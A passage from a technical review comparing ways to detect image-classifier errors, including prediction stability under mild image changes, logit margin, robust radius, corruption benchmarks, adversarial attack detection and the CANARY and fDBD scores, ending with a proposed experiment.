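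Kalita and Singh tested whether three other ways of measuring the change in confidence would close the gap. The best reached an AUROC of 0.833 on the frozen convolutional networks. Stronger operations lowered AUROC on the fully trained networks, from 0.903 at the mildest setting to 0.755 at the strongest. Adding label stability to a model that already used softmax confidence and the logit margin raised AUROC by only 0.001.

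Among predictions with at least 90% confidence, label stability was no better than guessing, with an AUROC of 0.508. The stability score reached 0.692 and the logit margin 0.773. Each evaluation had only about 15 errors in this range, but the result contrasts with Yan and Weng's finding that the radius's performance declined less than that of other scores at high confidence.

Altered images did help when Kalita and Singh averaged each network's outputs over flipped and slightly shifted copies of an image and used the confidence of the average. This raised AUROC from 0.920 to 0.939 on the fully trained CIFAR-10 networks, contrary to their prediction, but made no difference for the thirteen mixed architectures. Their explanation is that averaging can improve the network's estimate of the class probabilities, whereas counting disagreements gives a noisier version of the same estimate. The gain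 of 0.019 is about as large as the radius's advantage over softmax confidence on the RAT-trained WideResNet, so averaging would be a useful baseline for the radius. It also requires no search for the boundary.

The retinal scans show how a prediction can be stable and wrong without anyone deliberately making it so. A frozen ResNet-18 classified only 63% of the scans correctly, yet its predictions stayed the same under 91% of the operations. The training data contained few scans with drusen, which are deposits under the retina, and the network recognised only 12% of drusen scans. Its wrong predictions for these scans were as stable as its other predictions. Correcting the logits for the difference in class frequencies raised the networks' average recognition rate for drusen from 14% to 53%.

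### Comparing predictions with the same margin

To find out why instability added so little, Kalita and Singh sorted the images in each of 84 evaluations into ten groups by logit margin. Within each group that had enough errors, they tested whether the logits of wrong predictions moved further under the six operations than those of correct predictions. The AUROC averaged 0.515 and was above 0.5 in only 37 of the 84 evaluations. Wrong predictions flip more often mainly because their margins are smaller, and the margin can be measured without applying any operations.

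This test comes close to the redundancy condition from the theory section, but it holds only the margin fixed and not all the logits.

The result is also weak evidence about the radius. Noise moves the logits further where the network's gradients are steeper, so if wrong predictions had steeper gradients than correct predictions with the same margin, noise should have moved their logits further. But Kalita and Singh averaged the movement over all six operations. On CIFAR-10, rotation and brightening change the pixels six or seven times as much as noise does, measured by Euclidean length, so a difference in gradients could easily disappear in the average. The result for noise alone would have been more informative.

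They also used the margin to predict which images would be stable, without applying the operations to them. They measured how far the logits moved on a separate set of images, which didn't need labels. From this they calculated a margin cutoff high enough that at most 5% of similar images should both exceed it and flip under some operation. In practice, only 0.02% did. About 23% of images exceeded the cutoff, and the network was right on 98.9% of those, compared with 82.6% of the rest. The share above the cutoff ranged from 1.2% for frozen convolutional networks on CIFAR-10 to 63.5% for transformers on STL-10.

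### Corrupted images

On CIFAR-10-C, the stability score was again slightly worse than softmax confidence overall, at 0.828 against 0.835. The results varied widely by type of corruption. Stability beat the logit margin by 0.05 to 0.11 on images with added noise, but was worse by about 0.04 on blurred images.

Noise makes these networks overconfident, with an average confidence 38 percentage points above their accuracy. Blurring removes some of the noise, so a prediction that changes after blurring probably depended on the noise. On noisy images, a score based only on blurring reached an AUROC of 0.878, compared with 0.753 for the margin, so the blurred image gives information that the original output lacks.

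A user would still have to know what kind of corruption to expect. Kalita and Singh fitted a combined score, using both confidence and stability, to labelled images and compared it with a score fitted to confidence alone. The gain on noisy images depended on which images they used for fitting:

| Images used for fitting | Gain in AUROC on noisy images |
|---|---|
| The same kind of noise | +0.13 |
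| All other corruptions, including other kinds of noise | +0.067 |
| Clean images only | +0.009 |
| Other corruptions, with no noise of any kind | +0.002 |

When they fitted the score without blurred images and tested it on blur, adding stability lowered AUROC by 0.046. Yan and Weng plotted a much broader benefit for RAT, covering every kind of corruption.

### Detecting attacks is a different task

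Kalita and Singh attacked the fully trained CIFAR-10 networks with PGD and tested whether each score separated clean images from attacked ones. AUROC here is the chance that a clean image scores higher than an attacked one.

| Attack budget | Softmax confidence | Stability score | Movement of internal features |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2/255 | 0.37 | 0.83 | 0.91 |
| 4/255 | 0.11 | 0.80 | 0.94 |
| 8/255 | 0.02 | 0.73 | 0.89 |

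Softmax confidence is worse than guessing because the attack makes the network more confident in the wrong class than it usually is in the right one. The stability score beat it in all 42 evaluations at every budget, as the researchers had predicted. The best score measured how far the network's internal features moved under the same operations. An attacker who knows about the stability score can evade it, but far fewer attacks then change the prediction.

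These results are consistent with the ones on clean images because a successful attack within a small budget leaves the image close to the boundary, while an ordinary error can lie far from it (see the theory section).

*Adversarial Detection for Pre-trained Classifiers via Lipschitz-Margin Analysis with Certification* uses this fact to guarantee that a detector catches attacks. Before the attack, the attacker's target class has a lower logit than the correct class. If the difference between the two logits can change by at most 10 per unit of Euclidean distance and the attack budget is 0.5, the target class can lead by at most 5 after the attack. A detector that rejects every prediction with a logit margin of 5 or less therefore catches every successful attack within the budget.

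For most ordinary networks, nobody knows a useful limit on how fast the margin can grow, so the detector must estimate one near each image. On a CIFAR-10 network, the detectors rejected every attack tested within the budget, and the guarantee covered 62% to 82% of those attacks. But at a budget of 0.5, one of the detectors also rejected 93.6% of clean images. Adversarial training lowered this to 32.2%, and the detector still caught at least 99% of the attacks.

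The guarantee doesn't cover ordinary errors, because it requires a correctly classified original within the attack budget. A photograph that the network misclassifies without any attack may have no such original. The detector in the example accepts such a photograph if its margin is 8.

The same work compares its detectors with A²D, an earlier attack detector that measures how large a change it takes to cross the decision boundary, which is nearly the robust radius. On a vision transformer, A²D caught 89.5% of attacks within a small budget while rejecting 11.2% of clean images. Distance to the boundary can therefore detect attacks well, even though Yan and Weng found it worse than softmax confidence at detecting ordinary errors on ImageNet. Capelli, de Souza Rosa and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-Layer Confidence Scoring for Detection of Out-of-Distribution Samples*, warn that methods for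 estimating confidence often fail on attacked or unfamiliar inputs. They propose a score based on several of the network's layers to estimate confidence and detect both kinds of input.

### A signal that softmax confidence leaves out

In *A Canary in the Neural Mine*, Shin and Kim (2026) looked beyond stability under mild operations for signals that could add to softmax confidence. They examined the features that a network passes to its last layer and found much the same redundancy. For example, comparing an image with training images of its predicted class, instead of with all training images, raised the AUROC of a feature-based score by 0.056, but the gain shrank to about 0.002 once they combined the score with softmax confidence. The last layer already uses the features that separate the classes, so measuring them again adds little.

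One signal did add to softmax confidence. Shin and Kim remove the 512 directions in which the features of correctly classified training images vary most. In the remaining directions, they measure how far an image is from correctly classified training images of its predicted class. A large distance means the image is unusual for that class in ways the last layer mostly ignores. Their method, CANARY, combines this distance with softmax confidence, using a weight they choose on clean images.

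They tested CANARY on five ImageNet networks and 77 sets of corrupted or otherwise unusual images, a total of 385 combinations. Their main measure is excess AURC, the AURC minus the lowest value possible at the same accuracy. For the ten predictions in the first section, excess AURC is 0.058 − 0.031 = 0.027. CANARY matched or improved on softmax confidence in 382 of the 385 combinations, but most of the gains were small. Average AUROC rose from 0.8537 to 0.8545 on a vision transformer and from 0.8318 to 0.8406 on an EfficientNet, where softmax confidence was weakest.

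Shin and Kim's comparison also includes fDBD, a score based on distance to the decision boundary in the network's feature space. The table shows average AUROC on corrupted and unusual images.

| Dataset and network | Softmax confidence | fDBD |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100, ResNet-18 | 0.792 | 0.801 |
| CIFAR-100, WideResNet-28 | 0.787 | 0.800 |
| ImageNet, ViT-B/16 | 0.854 | 0.815 |
| ImageNet, ConvNeXt-B | 0.853 | 0.830 |
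| ImageNet, EfficientNet-B4 | 0.832 | 0.811 |

This resembles Yan and Weng's results, in which the radius did well on CIFAR-10 and badly on ImageNet. The radius may have done badly on ImageNet because RR-BS misses the nearest boundary. fDBD avoids that problem, because the boundary between any two classes is flat in feature space and the distance to it is easy to calculate. But fDBD also did worse than softmax confidence on ImageNet, so a poor search may not be the whole explanation.

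This is only weak evidence, because distances in features can differ from distances in pixels and the test images were not ordinary. ImageNet-R, which consists of drawings, sculptures and other renditions, was an exception to the ImageNet averages, with fDBD beating softmax confidence on all five networks.

CANARY can't detect an error when the image looks entirely typical of the wrong class. Shin and Kim suggest that also measuring the image's distance to the boundary might help with such errors, but they haven't tested this.

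### Why the radius could still win on CIFAR-10

Yan and Weng's radius had a higher AUROC than softmax confidence on both of their CIFAR-10 architectures, but Kalita and Singh's stability score nearly always had a lower one. The difference could come from the kind of change, the training or the baselines.

The radius measures the worst possible change, and the six operations are far from the worst. The noise operation typically changes each pixel value by about 0.01, many times the median radius in Yan and Weng's ordinary ResNet-18, but it flipped only 6% of CIFAR-10 predictions in the frozen convolutional networks because random changes mostly cancel out. For a 3,072-dimensional image with equally steep gradients in every direction, noise of 0.01 typically shifts a logit gap only as much as a worst-case change of 0.00018. The radius may therefore expose weaknesses that mild operations miss.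 It is also finer, because label stability can take only seven values and leaves many predictions tied.

Training is a less convincing explanation, because Yan and Weng's radius beat softmax confidence by slightly more on their ordinary WideResNet than on the RAT-trained one.

The baselines may explain part of the difference. Softmax confidence reached an AUROC of only 0.898 on Yan and Weng's ordinary WideResNet, compared with an average of 0.920 on Kalita and Singh's fully trained CIFAR-10 networks and 0.932 on the ordinary WideResNet in Zhu and colleagues' flat-minima experiments. The radius reached 0.926 on Yan and Weng's network, a clear improvement over softmax confidence there but about the same as softmax confidence achieved in the other two studies. These are different networks, so the comparison is only suggestive. Shin and Kim's finding that an added signal helps most where softmax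 confidence is weak is consistent with this explanation.

Rounding could weaken a softmax baseline. In 32-bit arithmetic, softmax confidence rounds to exactly 1 once the logit margin exceeds about 17, so the most confident predictions become tied, although the logit margin still ranks them. Yan and Weng didn't report the logit margin, so we can't tell whether ties affected their results. But a weak baseline can't easily explain the result on the RAT-trained WideResNet, where softmax confidence scored 0.937 and the radius still did better.

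### An experiment to separate the explanations

An experimenter could train several WideResNets normally and several with RAT, using Mixup and the same number of passes for all. For each network, they would compute softmax confidence, the logit margin, the stability score and the radius, which they would find with a strong search such as PGD. On one set of held-out images, they would fit a model that estimates the network's chance of being correct from all its logits, a second that also uses the radius, and a third that uses stability instead of the radius. Comparing the three models on fresh images would show how much the radius and stability each add to the logits.

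| Result on fresh images | Explanation it supports |
|---|---|
| The radius improves on the logits in both kinds of network, but stability doesn't | Worst-case changes reveal more than mild ones |
| The radius improves on the logits only in RAT-trained networks | RAT makes the radius informative |
| The radius beats softmax confidence, but adds nothing to the logits | Softmax confidence was a weak baseline |

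CIFAR-100 would suit this experiment better than CIFAR-10, where accurate networks make too few errors to give a clear answer, especially since fitting the models would use up some of those errors. Repeating the comparison on ImageNet with a strong search would also show whether the radius performs worse there because RR-BS fails to find the nearest boundary.

Part of the experiment requires no training, because the fourteen fully trained CIFAR-10 networks that Kalita and Singh used are publicly available. Anyone could use them to estimate the radius of each test image and check whether, among predictions with the same logit margin, the wrong ones have smaller radii.
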